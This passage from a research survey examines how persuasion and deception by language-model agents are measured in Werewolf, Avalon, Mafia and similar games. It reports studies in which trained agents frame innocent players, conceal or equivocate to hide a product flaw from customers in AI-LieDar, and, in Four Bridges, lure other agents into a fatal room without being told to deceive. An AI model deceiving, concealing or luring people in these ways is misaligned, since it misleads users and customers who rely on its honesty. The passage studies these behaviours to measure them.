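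R_read is the average reading score, and R_inf is the influence reward. R_aux rewards useful events such as voting out a werewolf or protecting a teammate. P_fmt penalises badly formatted replies, and P_leak penalises publicly revealing information that the rules require a player to keep secret. The λs are weights, but the paper doesn't give their values.

One policy then learned to play every seat on one side, against opponents that didn't learn. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The researchers also tested the nine-player village policy against nine other models, playing 100 games against each. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against an untrained Qwen3-4B.

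These are high win rates for the village side, which usually loses. The win rate is only partly independent of the reward. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues regard it as an outside test of what the agents learned because winning wasn't rewarded, but the agents did earn points for voting out werewolves and for getting others to vote them out, which is how the village wins.

### Followers who are copies

In the tests against nine models, the other players followed the policy's intended vote between 58% and 73% of the time, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues treat as a measure of successful influence. But the policy played all the village seats, so a villager's teammates were copies of the same policy. The rates may include these copies following one another, because the influence reward covers every player except the speaker and the paper's definition of following doesn't exclude the copies.

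Suppose the nine-player game has three werewolves, as in the version Wu and colleagues used. While everyone is alive, a villager has eight other players to influence, of whom five are copies and three are werewolves. If every copy follows and no werewolf does, the rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, which is within the reported range. The werewolves already know who the werewolves are and have little reason to help. The experiment therefore has no independent, undecided player like Felix for the policy to persuade.

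The copies still have to work out who the werewolves are and share their different private information in words, and coordinating votes is part of the game. But copies of one policy may also agree because they reason alike, or because they have developed conventions that an outsider wouldn't understand, like the crew's habit of voting for whoever spoke. Changing the werewolves doesn't test for this, because the teammates stay the same. A better test would put the trained policy in one village seat and other models in the other village seats.

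He and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of teammates in training matters. A policy trained on a whole team at once did about as well on the training games as one trained in a single seat beside frozen teammates (80.3% against 81.1%). On new games, the whole-team policy reached only about 47%, compared with 54.4% for the single-seat policy at its best.

Their own tests also put copies of the model in every seat on the team. In one printed game, a villager called Michelle, who is the seer, reports that Donald is innocent. She adds that Kathleen and Laura are pushing to target Shirley, which seems suspicious. The other three villagers repeat her accusation word for word, including Shirley, who refers to herself by name as if she were someone else. All four vote for Kathleen, who is a werewolf, and the village wins. Measured by votes, Michelle was extremely persuasive, but a human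 player might have found the other villagers' behavior strange.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had evaluators rate complete games without knowing which policy had played them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trained policy's games averaged 2.52 for overall value, compared with 1.43 for the untrained policy's. The difference in how human-like the play seemed was smaller and not statistically significant.

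It is unclear whether people gave most of these ratings. The paper says the evaluators were invited human participants, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus. Each policy received 89 ratings, and the "scalable" part of the evaluation contains 74 pairs of games. A language model may have rated those 74 games for each policy, with people supplying only the other 15 ratings. The trained policy kept its advantage when the researchers excluded games against Qwen3.7-Plus, but this doesn't show that human raters would agree with a model's ratings.

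### Which gains survive a new opponent

He and colleagues tested their agents against Qwen3.8-27B, which they had not used in training. They separated the results for the majority, who have to find the hidden players, from the results for the hidden side.

| Side the policy played | Opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 44.4% | 61.1% |
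| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority's improvement carried over almost completely to the new opponent, Qwen. The hidden side gained more than 20 points against Gemma, the training opponent, but nothing against Qwen. He et al. infer that the deception had adapted to the training opponent, which also fits how the hidden side's lies changed.

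The difference may arise because the two sides have to convince different players. Villagers mainly need to convince other villagers, and in these tests the same policy plays them whoever the opponent is. After training, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 Werewolf games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37. Werewolves need to convince the villagers on the opposing team, so the players they have to convince change with the opponent.

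On this reading, the majority's results don't show that its speech would persuade unfamiliar teammates, and the hidden side's results are the harder test of persuasion. The hidden side had learned what worked on Gemma, much as a Refiner learns what works on its Measurer. He and colleagues suggest training against varied opponents, which would at least keep an agent from relying on one listener's habits.

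## Measuring whether a listener was persuaded

Researchers mostly judge game-playing agents by their win rate, which doesn't show whether an agent won by persuading the other players, by working out their roles, by facing careless opponents or by luck.

An Avalon agent called GRAIL shows how much an agent can achieve with little persuasion. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, which was built to play only on the good side, in a six-player version with two evil players and no Merlin. GRAIL estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the proposed teams, the votes and the mission results, using a small network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games and the rule that exactly two players are evil. A language model reads the chat, can nudge each estimate up or down, and writes GRAIL's messages.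 But GRAIL votes by a fixed rule, approving a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

Three GRAIL agents and one person played the good side against two people on the evil side in a study with 44 human participants. The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%), compared with 4 of 15 (27%) when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced the GRAIL agents. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

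GRAIL seems to win mainly through deduction. Against AI opponents, it still won 75% of its games when the researchers stopped the chat from affecting its estimates, even with a small language model writing the messages. In the human study, its votes distinguished teams with evil players from teams without them better than people's votes did. Rahimirad and colleagues write that GRAIL "often fails to convey reasoning persuasively".

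Their experiments with mixed teams support this. A team of four agents of an older type, ReCon, won 20% of its games as the good side. The team won 23% with one ReCon agent replaced by a GRAIL agent, 43% with two replaced, and 65% with three. Apparently, a single player who read the game well couldn't persuade three weaker teammates, and the team improved only when more of its members could judge for themselves. Each figure comes from 40 games, so the small differences mean little.

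The people in the study also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of the human players on the good side, but a listener can find a comment helpful without changing their vote.

### The same game with and without the message

A more direct way to measure persuasion is to run two copies of a game that are identical until a speaker gives a message in one copy but not in the other. If the listeners consistently behave differently in the two copies, the message caused the difference. This is a *counterfactual* measure, because the second copy shows what would have happened without the message.

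A person can't forget a speech and hear the discussion again without it, so researchers have to compare separate groups of people. With language models, a program can save the state of the game and restart it with or without the speech, as often as the budget allows.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues calculated the follow shift from votes before and after a message. It can also be calculated from two copies of the game, one with the message and one without, by subtracting the share of listeners who vote the intended way without the message from the share who do so with it.

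Suppose Ben wants five listeners to vote for David. Two do so without his speech and four do so with it, so the follow shift is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. Comparing two copies of the game has an advantage over voting twice in one game, because listeners in the second copy haven't already committed themselves in a first vote.

One pair of runs is not enough, because about one vote in seven changed when Li and colleagues replayed games without altering any wording. If five listeners each change their vote independently at that rate, at least one vote will change in about half of replays. A shift of 0.2 from one pair of runs could therefore easily be noise.

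The problem is worse with undecided listeners. Suppose each of the five votes for David half the time, whatever Ben does. A single pair of runs will still produce a follow shift of 0.4 or more about one time in six. The standard error of the shift is

√(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) ≈ 0.32

With 40 runs of each version, the standard error of the average shift falls to 0.05, so a true shift of 0.4 would be easy to detect.

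The researcher also has to decide what Ben does in the copy without the message. If he says nothing, the comparison measures the effect of speaking rather than staying silent, and the others may find his silence suspicious. If he makes a bland remark, it measures the effect of his accusation. If he gives the first draft of the same speech, it measures the effect of rewording, so this comparison would suit the Refiner.

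The follow shift also depends on when the vote is taken. If four listeners support Ben right after his speech but two of them change their minds after David's reply, the follow shift is 0.4 at first and zero at the end of the day. The first figure measures only the effect of Ben's speech, while the second also includes how well his case held up against David's reply, which decides the game.

### What an accusation does to beliefs

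Votes are infrequent, and a speech can change someone's mind without changing their vote. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, therefore measured beliefs directly. They generated 200 games of seven-player Werewolf, played by seven open models whose prompts gave no advice on strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another, and labelled each as a soft suspicion ("he may be a werewolf") or a direct accusation ("he is a werewolf"). Two of the researchers also labelled 150 of the messages, and Claude's label matched the one they agreed on in 144 cases.

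For each message, the researchers chose one or two surviving players on the village side as observers. They gave the model under test everything the observer had seen up to that point and asked it to rate the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). They then showed the model the message and its own earlier answers, and asked it to rate how far the message had shifted its belief about each player, again from −3 to +3, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion.

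The main test covered 29 open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Eleven of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 40 configurations. A preliminary test added six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even before the accusation, the models could partly distinguish werewolves from villagers. The smallest open models, with up to 4 billion parameters, rated true werewolves an average of 0.80 points higher than true villagers. The gap was about 1.3 points for models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 points for the commercial ones.

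The next table gives the average shifts after a direct accusation.

| Model under test | Villager accuses: shift for the accused | Villager accuses: shift for the accuser | Werewolf accuses: shift for the accused | Werewolf accuses: shift for the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 4 billion parameters | 0.94 | −0.54 | 0.70 | −0.47 |
| Open, 5–9 billion | 1.03 | −0.75 | 0.88 | −0.73 |
| Open, 10–29 billion | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
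| Open, 30 billion or more | 0.96 | −0.44 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| Commercial | 0.52 | −0.26 | −0.13 | 0.50 |

The open models became more suspicious of a player who was accused and less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was a werewolf. Soft suspicions also made them more suspicious of the target, but about half as strongly. The larger open models gave werewolves less credit for accusing somebody, but they still became more suspicious of the target. When a werewolf accused somebody, the commercial models instead became more suspicious of the werewolf and slightly less suspicious of the target.

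The most common answer was a shift of zero, so an average of 0.96 doesn't mean that a typical accusation moved a typical model by about one point.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the cases by how much the model trusted the accuser beforehand. This table gives the shift in belief about the accused, with suspicions and accusations combined.

| Models and accuser | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
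|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, villager accuses | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Open models, werewolf accuses | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Commercial models, villager accuses | 0.63 | 0.35 | −0.46 |
| Commercial models, werewolf accuses | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

When a model trusted the accuser, it followed the accusation about as readily whether the accuser was a werewolf or a villager. This was also true of the commercial models, which suggests that their advantage comes mainly from distrusting the right players.

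Following a trusted accuser isn't necessarily a mistake, though Yang and colleagues describe the open models as credulous. Felix can't see Ben's and David's roles, so if he trusts them equally, he has no reason to react differently to their accusations. A sensible listener might also produce the similar shifts of 0.94 and 0.96. The researchers can't show that a model reacted too strongly, because they have no standard for how much the evidence should have changed its belief. Believing too little can also lose the game, as it did for the villagers in Costa and Vicente's four-player Mafia who voted out a truthful detective.

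The smallest models made a clearer error. When a werewolf they already distrusted accused another player, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.30 points and their suspicion of the werewolf fell by 0.56. In the same situation, the largest open models' suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12 and their suspicion of the werewolf rose by 0.47.

### Reported beliefs and actual votes

Yang and colleagues didn't ask the models to vote, so their results show persuasion only if players' reported beliefs reliably predict what they would do.

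Asking a model how far a message shifted its belief may lead it to report a shift, especially when it can see its earlier answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that displaying the earlier answer may anchor the later one, but they chose this method because a model asked twice from scratch might reassess the whole game and not just the new message. Asking the same question after an irrelevant remark would show how much of a reported shift the question produces by itself.

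A vote also depends on how suspects compare. Suppose Felix rates his suspicion of Emma at +3 and of David at −1. An accusation that raises David's rating by two points changes Felix's beliefs a great deal, but he will still vote for Emma. If David and Ben are instead tied as his top suspects, a shift of one point can decide his vote. The same average belief shift can change many votes or none.

Players may also vote against their stated belief, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it voted out the detective in the game that Costa and Vicente print. A player may do this for a good reason, such as to avoid splitting the vote when no one else supports its preferred target, but a model may just be inconsistent.

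The vote probabilities that Sarkar and colleagues used in training are closer to behaviour than self-reports are. For models that don't expose such probabilities, a study could collect beliefs and votes from separate copies of the same game and check how well one predicts the other.

### Changing the wording but keeping the content

Even a reliable follow shift doesn't show why a speech worked. The speech might contain better reasons or present the same reasons more effectively. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of presentation in their replays of 30 Werewolf games.

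In their system, a player first produces a structured statement of its intended move, such as recommending that Player 2 vote for Player 1. A model then turns that statement into a sentence, and the other players see only the sentence. The researchers could rewrite the sentence without changing the move. In one message criticising a player, for example, "suppressing the Seer's information" became "shut down the Seer's info" in the simpler version.

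A program checked that each rewrite kept the same players, roles and recommended action, and a second model checked that it kept the reasons. If a rewrite failed, the system tried once more, and if the retry also failed, it used the original sentence. It used the original for about 1% of the rewrites meant to make the language simpler, richer or neutral, but for 11% in the setting that made everything blunt, which would weaken any effect of bluntness.

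The researchers changed each surviving player's messages in turn, giving 289 combinations of player and day. They replayed each combination once with simple, once with neutral and once with rich language, and twice without rewriting to measure how much the game varied anyway. To reduce noise, all versions shared the same model outputs up to the player's first altered message. The politeness experiment used the same 289 combinations, and the two experiments together took 4,335 replays.

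| Comparison | Difference in changed votes, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language against unaltered replay | 2.1 | −0.7 to 4.8 |
| Rich language against unaltered replay | 1.8 | −0.8 to 4.6 |
| Simple language against neutral paraphrase | 4.2 | 1.3 to 7.3 |
| Rich language against neutral paraphrase | 3.9 | 1.2 to 6.5 |

The effects look twice as large when compared with the neutral paraphrase because the paraphrase happened to change fewer votes than an unaltered replay did. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the 15 tests. Politeness did no better, with effects on votes between −1.4 and 1.0 points.

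These figures count every vote that differs from the original game, whether or not it moves in the direction the speaker wanted, so they are not follow shifts. If two of five listeners switch to Ben's target and one switches away, three votes have changed but the follow shift is only 0.2. A style could therefore change many votes without being any more persuasive.

The result for trust is firmer. Each player rated the others' reliability from 1 to 10, and the style of language changed these ratings by no more than about 0.03 points beyond the usual variation. The listeners could probably have noticed the difference in style, since two researchers and two models all told the simple passages from the rich ones in every pair they compared.

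Politeness was difficult to vary without also changing the content. Li and colleagues also had the model write indirect hints, but the two researchers who checked a sample agreed that the meaning had survived in only one hint out of 13. "Everyone can decide what that pattern means" is barely an accusation compared with "Player 5 looks like a werewolf." Li and colleagues left the hints out of the replays. Across the whole sample, the two researchers agreed poorly about whether the meaning had survived, because one found far more losses than the other.

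All the players ran on DeepSeek's chat model. The experiment is good evidence that this model doesn't trust a speaker less for using simple English, but another model might. The intervals for votes also don't rule out a modest effect, and an effect of 4 points could matter in a close game.

### Persuasive tendencies in models and people

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the speaker, examining whether models that prefer to assert themselves do better in groups than models that prefer to go along with others.

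A 70-item questionnaire covered situations such as negotiations, presentations and everyday decisions. Ten items came from the psychological literature, and 12 language models wrote the other 60. Each answer received a score from 0 (most compliant) to 100 (most persuasive). The models' averages ranged from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2. Even the models that the paper calls compliant gave mostly persuasive answers, so they are compliant only compared with the others.

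The researchers then had each model play 72 games of eight-player Werewolf with random roles. Models nearer the persuasive end won 40% to 51% of their games, while those nearer the compliant end won 54% to 57%. The compliant group also identified roles correctly more often, at 44% to 53% compared with 35% to 42%.

Only two wins separate the best of the more persuasive models, which won 37 of its 72 games, from the weakest of the more compliant ones, which won 39. The paper gives no significance tests or standardised effect sizes. With 72 games, the standard error of a model's win rate is about six percentage points. The models also range from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger model could win more for reasons unrelated to compliance.

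He, Huang and colleagues also tested six fixed arrangements of models and roles, with 20 games each. Werewolf teams won 45% of their games in two arrangements with compliant werewolves and 10% in two arrangements with persuasive ones. The researchers conclude that a compliant style helps a werewolf hide.

The paper's own table casts doubt on this. It lists how often each company's models identified roles, so readers can work out which models played the werewolves. In both arrangements with the 10% win rate, the werewolves were GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5, which is much older than most of the other models. In one of the arrangements with the 45% win rate (nine of 20 games), they were GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, the two lowest scorers on the questionnaire. The same pair, equally compliant, won only 20% (four of 20 games) in another arrangement, where the village roles were distributed differently.

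To compare people with the models, 20 participants completed the questionnaire. They generally scored lower than the models and differed more from one another. Twelve of them met the conditions for the Werewolf games, in which one person played with seven models. The village won seven out of ten games when the person was on its side, against 18 out of 20 in the model-only arrangement chosen for comparison. The werewolves won eight out of ten games when the person was a werewolf, against nine out of 20 for the models alone.

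The paper calls these patterns consistent with the results from models, but ten games are too few to establish much. Human werewolves could also have won often because people lie more convincingly than the models, or because the models are bad at reading people. The study doesn't measure how listeners reacted to what a player said, so it can't show whether persuasive speech failed to convince them or convinced them while also drawing attention to the speaker.

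### What each benchmark isolates

In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected recordings of people playing social deduction games and labelled what the players said by strategy, such as accusation, defence or a call for action. These labels describe what a speaker tried to do, not whether the attempt worked. A correlation between these strategies and votes can't show whether they worked either, because players may choose to accuse people who are already under suspicion.

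A Werewolf benchmark from Foaster comes closer to measuring the effect of each message. In one game, the program recorded how willing each villager was to eliminate Nina, a werewolf, after successive messages. Eve, the seer, had inspected Nina overnight but kept the result private and based her argument on the earlier election of a mayor.

| Point in the discussion | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
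| Before the discussion | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| After Eve questions Nina's motives | 58% | 62% | 55% |
| After Liam links Nina to Mona, the other werewolf | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| After Hugo questions Mona | about 65% | 75% | 75% |
| After Mona and Nina defend themselves | about 65% | 73% | 70% |
| After Bob announces his vote against Nina | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Foaster describes Bob's announcement as the turning point. After he spoke, Bob's willingness rose by 20 points, Hugo's by 12 and Liam's by 10. The speaker's own figure also rose the most after Liam's and Hugo's messages. The speakers' gains may reflect commitment to a position already taken, so a measure of influence over others should leave them out. There is also no version of the game without Bob's message to compare against, so Hugo and Liam might have become more certain anyway as the discussion went on.

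Foaster also reports "manipulation success", the percentage of days on which the village eliminates an innocent player while the tested model plays the werewolves. GPT-5 scored about 93% on the first day, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 60% and GPT-OSS about 14%. The game has two werewolves and four villagers, and one villager normally dies on the first night. If the five survivors eliminated somebody at random, they would choose a villager 60% of the time. GPT-5's score is well above that, but Gemini's is no higher than a werewolf might achieve without persuading anybody. Most of the other models scored below 60%.

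Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia isolates roles by changing one seat at a time. Its formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p, is logit(p) = v × (m − d), where m and d are the mafioso's and detective's scores and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. A researcher can compare two mafiosi by keeping the detective and the villager the same. The villager has to stay the same because v also affects the win rate. If m is 0.5 higher than d, the same mafioso wins 62% of games against a villager with v = 1 and 73% against one with v = 2.

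A role score still combines several skills. GPT-5 Mini, the best detective, revealed its finding in the first round in 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, never revealed that it was the detective. Much of the difference between their scores may therefore come from how often they revealed what they knew. To compare their persuasiveness, a researcher would have to look only at games in which the detective did so, or give both models the same claim to make.

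*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model would make the same choice as a successful human player. The test uses more than 100 hours of a televised Werewolf show, in which skilled players compete and a host explains the strategies afterwards. The model receives the public history of a game up to a decisive moment and answers a multiple-choice question. The correct answer is based on what the most valuable player on the winning side said or did next. Making persuasive statements is one of five skills tested, alongside inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception and weighing alternatives. About half of the models scored below 0.50. For an example in the paper with nine options, guessing would score 0.11 on average.

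This avoids giving a model credit for having strong teammates. But choosing a good line from a list is easier than thinking of one and putting it into words, and no listener hears the model's choice. The test also assumes that the winner's choice was the best one, though a different speech might have worked equally well. An excellent speech by a player who lost would never be counted as a correct answer.

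### Other things that move a vote

Length is a likely confounder in measuring persuasion. Training lengthened both the Refiner's speeches and the Minion's messages. A long speech can contain more reasons, but it also takes up more of the listener's prompt. He, Huang and colleagues set a maximum length for every model, as Costa and Vicente did. A strict limit makes the comparison fairer but can remove the arguments that made a speech persuasive. Another option is to compare a long speech with an equally long one that makes a weaker case.

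Speaking order also affects who wins. In Mini-Mafia, the detective's side won 71.7% of games in which the detective spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall. The mafioso won 41.5% when speaking last and 35.4% overall. Comparing against the overall figures understates the effect, because they include the games in which that player spoke last. With three players in random order, each speaks last about a third of the time, so the detective's side must have won about 61% of the remaining games and the mafioso about 32%. The advantage of speaking last is therefore roughly 11 percentage points for the detective's side and 9 for the mafioso. Random order evens out this advantage over many games, but in a single game it can easily be mistaken for persuasive skill.

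Names had a smaller effect. Across Costa and Vicente's 14,000 games, players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. The names were also assigned at random, so they did not favour any one model.

The choice of listeners is harder to correct for, because some are much easier to persuade than others. Rahimirad and colleagues found that good-side agents built on the largest Llama 3.1 model won less often than those built on the next size down. In the chats, the larger model tended to give in to requests from evil players, such as "I should be in the party", so an evil player would look very persuasive against it. A listener who believes nobody would look resistant to lies but would also ignore an honest seer. A fair test therefore needs several kinds of listener and both true and false claims, with separate results for each.

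If every listener in a test runs on the same model, a speaker can score well by finding a phrase that works only on that model. Repeated replays will confirm the effect precisely, but they won't show whether it holds for other models. He, Li and colleagues trained hidden-side players whose gains against Gemma vanished against Qwen. More games against Gemma would not have revealed this.

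## When influence works by deception

A werewolf who tells everybody the truth loses, so the role requires some deception. Villagers have much less to hide, so if learned persuasion were mostly lying, it should help werewolves but do little for villagers.

Zhang and colleagues had teams of ReAct agents play each other, first without the Refiner and then with one team using it to reword its speeches. The table shows that team's win rates over 50 matches per setting.

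| Game and side | Without the Refiner | With the Refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, village | 18% | 52% |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 80% | 88% |
| Avalon, good | 72% | 72% |
| Avalon, evil | 16% | 50% |
| One Night, village | 56% | 76% |
| One Night, werewolf | 40% | 46% |

With so few matches, differences under about 20 points could be noise. Two of the three clear gains went to the village, and the third went to Avalon's evil side, so the Refiner helped players with little to hide as well as players who had to deceive. But win rates can't show how much of these gains came from false statements, since a villager may bluff and a werewolf may win votes with a fair criticism of another player's reasoning.

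### Kinds of deception

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception to include deliberately maintaining a false belief as well as creating one. A player can maintain a false belief without saying anything false.

The simplest kind of deception is a false statement, such as David's claim to be the seer. It is also the riskiest, because other players may be able to disprove it.

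A speaker conceals by leaving out something that would correct the listener. Emma knows that David is a werewolf, but when Felix asks what anybody knows about David, she talks about Carla's vote instead. Honest players conceal things too. In Zhang and colleagues' Werewolf example, the seer hid a true inspection result while steering the village towards a real werewolf.

Equivocation sounds like an answer but commits the speaker to nothing. If Carla asks David whether he inspected anyone last night, he might reply, "A seer would have to be careful about answering that today."

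A true statement can also mislead. In Avalon, an evil player sometimes plays "pass" on a mission to avoid suspicion. That player can later say, "The mission I was on succeeded," which is true but can lead the others to conclude wrongly that the player is good.

Saad and colleagues sort 37 tactics, some of them honest, by how the speaker treats information and what the speaker wants. Their scheme includes statements made without regard for whether they are true, such as technical-sounding nonsense. It also separates lies from honest mistakes. A villager and a werewolf can both say "Ben is a werewolf" when Ben is innocent, but only the werewolf knows the claim is false.

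One Night Ultimate Werewolf complicates these distinctions because cards move during the night. Suppose Emma starts as the werewolf, and Anna, the troublemaker, truthfully says that she swapped Ben's and Carla's cards. Emma then argues, "Ben looked nervous until Anna said that, and then he relaxed. He must have started as the werewolf, so Carla has the card now. Vote for Carla." Emma describes the swap correctly, and her conclusion would follow if Ben had started with the werewolf card, but that premise is flawed because it rests only on Ben's mood.

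Suppose Felix replies, "That makes sense. Carla, what do you say?" This doesn't show that Emma deceived him. He may have accepted only that a swap moves the card, which is true, and his question to Carla suggests that he hasn't made up his mind. Emma might still count the reply as a success, and training that rewards favorable replies might reinforce her message.

If the robber took Emma's card during the night, her claim "I'm not the werewolf" is now true, although she believes it is false. By the definition used here, she is still trying to deceive.

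### A move in the game or a habit

One way to interpret a trained agent's lies is as legal moves that the role requires. Every player expects them, and a werewolf who refuses to lie is playing badly. On this view, David's false claim is no more evidence of a model's honesty elsewhere than a bluff is of a poker player's.

Training can also turn deception into a habit. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that produce the model's answers outside the game, so a model that has won thousands of games by misleading people might mislead a customer.

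He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B to win hidden-role games, looked for both effects. They first had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the hidden side's speeches, giving it every player's secret information but not the game's result or which version of Qwen was playing. They required a supporting quotation for each label and dropped labels whose quotations didn't appear in the speech. They also checked 40 labels themselves, including 16 for false accusations or white lies, and judged all 16 correct.

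| Share of the hidden side's speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse a player known to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| State a game fact known to be false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tell a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the agents deceived but not how much. Framing, their term for accusing innocent players, nearly doubled between the end of imitation learning and the last reinforcement learning update, while false statements of fact fell by almost half. In one case of framing, a spy in the game Resistance said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." The other players could have checked a claim about how Robert voted, but no record could show whether his behaviour was suspicious.

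The table showing a fall in false statements doesn't cover every game or every kind of lie. It omits the secret-word game Undercover, where hidden players often describe the other side's word as their own. The researchers also label lies about a player's own role separately, so the table doesn't show whether fewer werewolves claimed to be the seer.

Some hidden players copied what honest players had said. In Chameleon, four citizens know a secret word and the Chameleon has to pretend to know it. Jeffrey, the Chameleon, gave the clue "wool," which a citizen had already used. He then repeated, almost word for word, another citizen's argument that Laura's clue, "south," didn't fit. The citizen believed the argument, but Jeffrey knew that Laura was innocent. All five players, including Laura, voted for her. Near-copies of opponents' speeches rose from 2% to 45% of the hidden side's speeches after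 120 training updates, then fell to 3% by update 240.

### Outside the game

He and colleagues used AI-LieDar to test whether these changes carried over. In AI-LieDar, a model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper. The researchers ran 290 dialogues with each version of the model.

| Response | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
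|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Conceals or equivocates | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Lies outright | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

The untrained model lied most. It told the customer it could "confidently say there are no known issues," whereas the imitation-trained model mentioned the zipper. Reinforcement learning reduced outright lying by a further 15.9 points (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5), but concealment and equivocation replaced the lies, and the share of truthful answers didn't rise.

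These results contradict the simplest version of the habit theory, in which a model rewarded for deceiving lies more everywhere. They also don't fit the idea that behaviour learned in the game stays there. In both settings, the model moved away from claims that somebody could disprove. This may not help the customer much, because an evasive answer can sell the same faulty product and is harder to prove dishonest afterwards.

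The experiment can't show that learning to deceive caused the change. The policy also learned to play on the majority side, where sharing private information helps, so it practiced honesty as well as deception. Training one copy only on hidden roles and another only on majority roles would separate their effects. The AI-LieDar results also come from a single training run of a small model, and GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the answers.

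### Deception without a deceptive role

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents deceive when no role requires it, using a game without werewolves or other deceptive roles. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room." An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two agents who share one earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

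One agent (the informed agent) receives a private message naming the death room. The others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room. Each vote is final and public. All the agents are told to maximise their own score, but none is told to deceive.

The informed agent still has a reason to keep quiet. If the agents spread out over all four rooms, it and two others earn 2 points each and the fourth loses 1, for a total of 5. If everybody avoids the death room, four agents have to fit into three rooms, and at best two earn 2 points each and two earn 1. The total rises to 6, but the informed agent may be one of the two who share a room and earn only 1.

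Casey and colleagues gave each of eight models the informed role in 49 games. Three other models labeled the messages, and fixed rules combined those labels with the game record. The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of the 392 games. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game, GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%, GLM-5.2 in 78%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not more honest.

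Only one game counted as deceptive because the agent made a false statement about a room or about what it knew. Most of the other deceptive games involved luring or withholding information. Claude Opus 5 usually lured, for instance by claiming a safe room for itself and proposing a "split" that assigned the death room to another player. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld information. In one game, after another player had chosen the death room, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, "Confirmed, I'll take [West]. Good luck everyone!"

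The 73% figure depends on a broad definition that counts an informed agent as deceptive if it says nothing about the death room. The prompt put the information under the heading "private knowledge," and Sonnet's notes from one game include a concern that revealing it might be "against rules." Some of the silence may therefore come from a mistaken belief that the agent had to keep the secret. That doesn't explain luring, because an agent can keep a secret without sending anybody to the death room.

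This is still a game with a score to maximise, so a model might behave differently where the harm is real. But the models had the same instructions and incentives, and their rates ranged from 6% to 100%, so the difference must come partly from the models themselves. The experiment doesn't show how they acquired these tendencies, or whether training on games contributed.

### What made the informed agents more honest

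Casey and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, one of which told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5 changed much, and the share of games in which it deceived fell from 100% to 76%.

In the other, all the players learned that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which player it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed high. Casey and colleagues suggest that this led the other players to ask who had the information, so the informed agent had to reveal it or deny having it.

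The same change made outright lies more common. The number of games in which the main deception was a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied knowing anything. Grok 4.6 played the informed agent in 28 of them. An agent can deceive by concealment alone when nobody asks, so a low rate of false statements in the original game was not good evidence that a model wouldn't lie.

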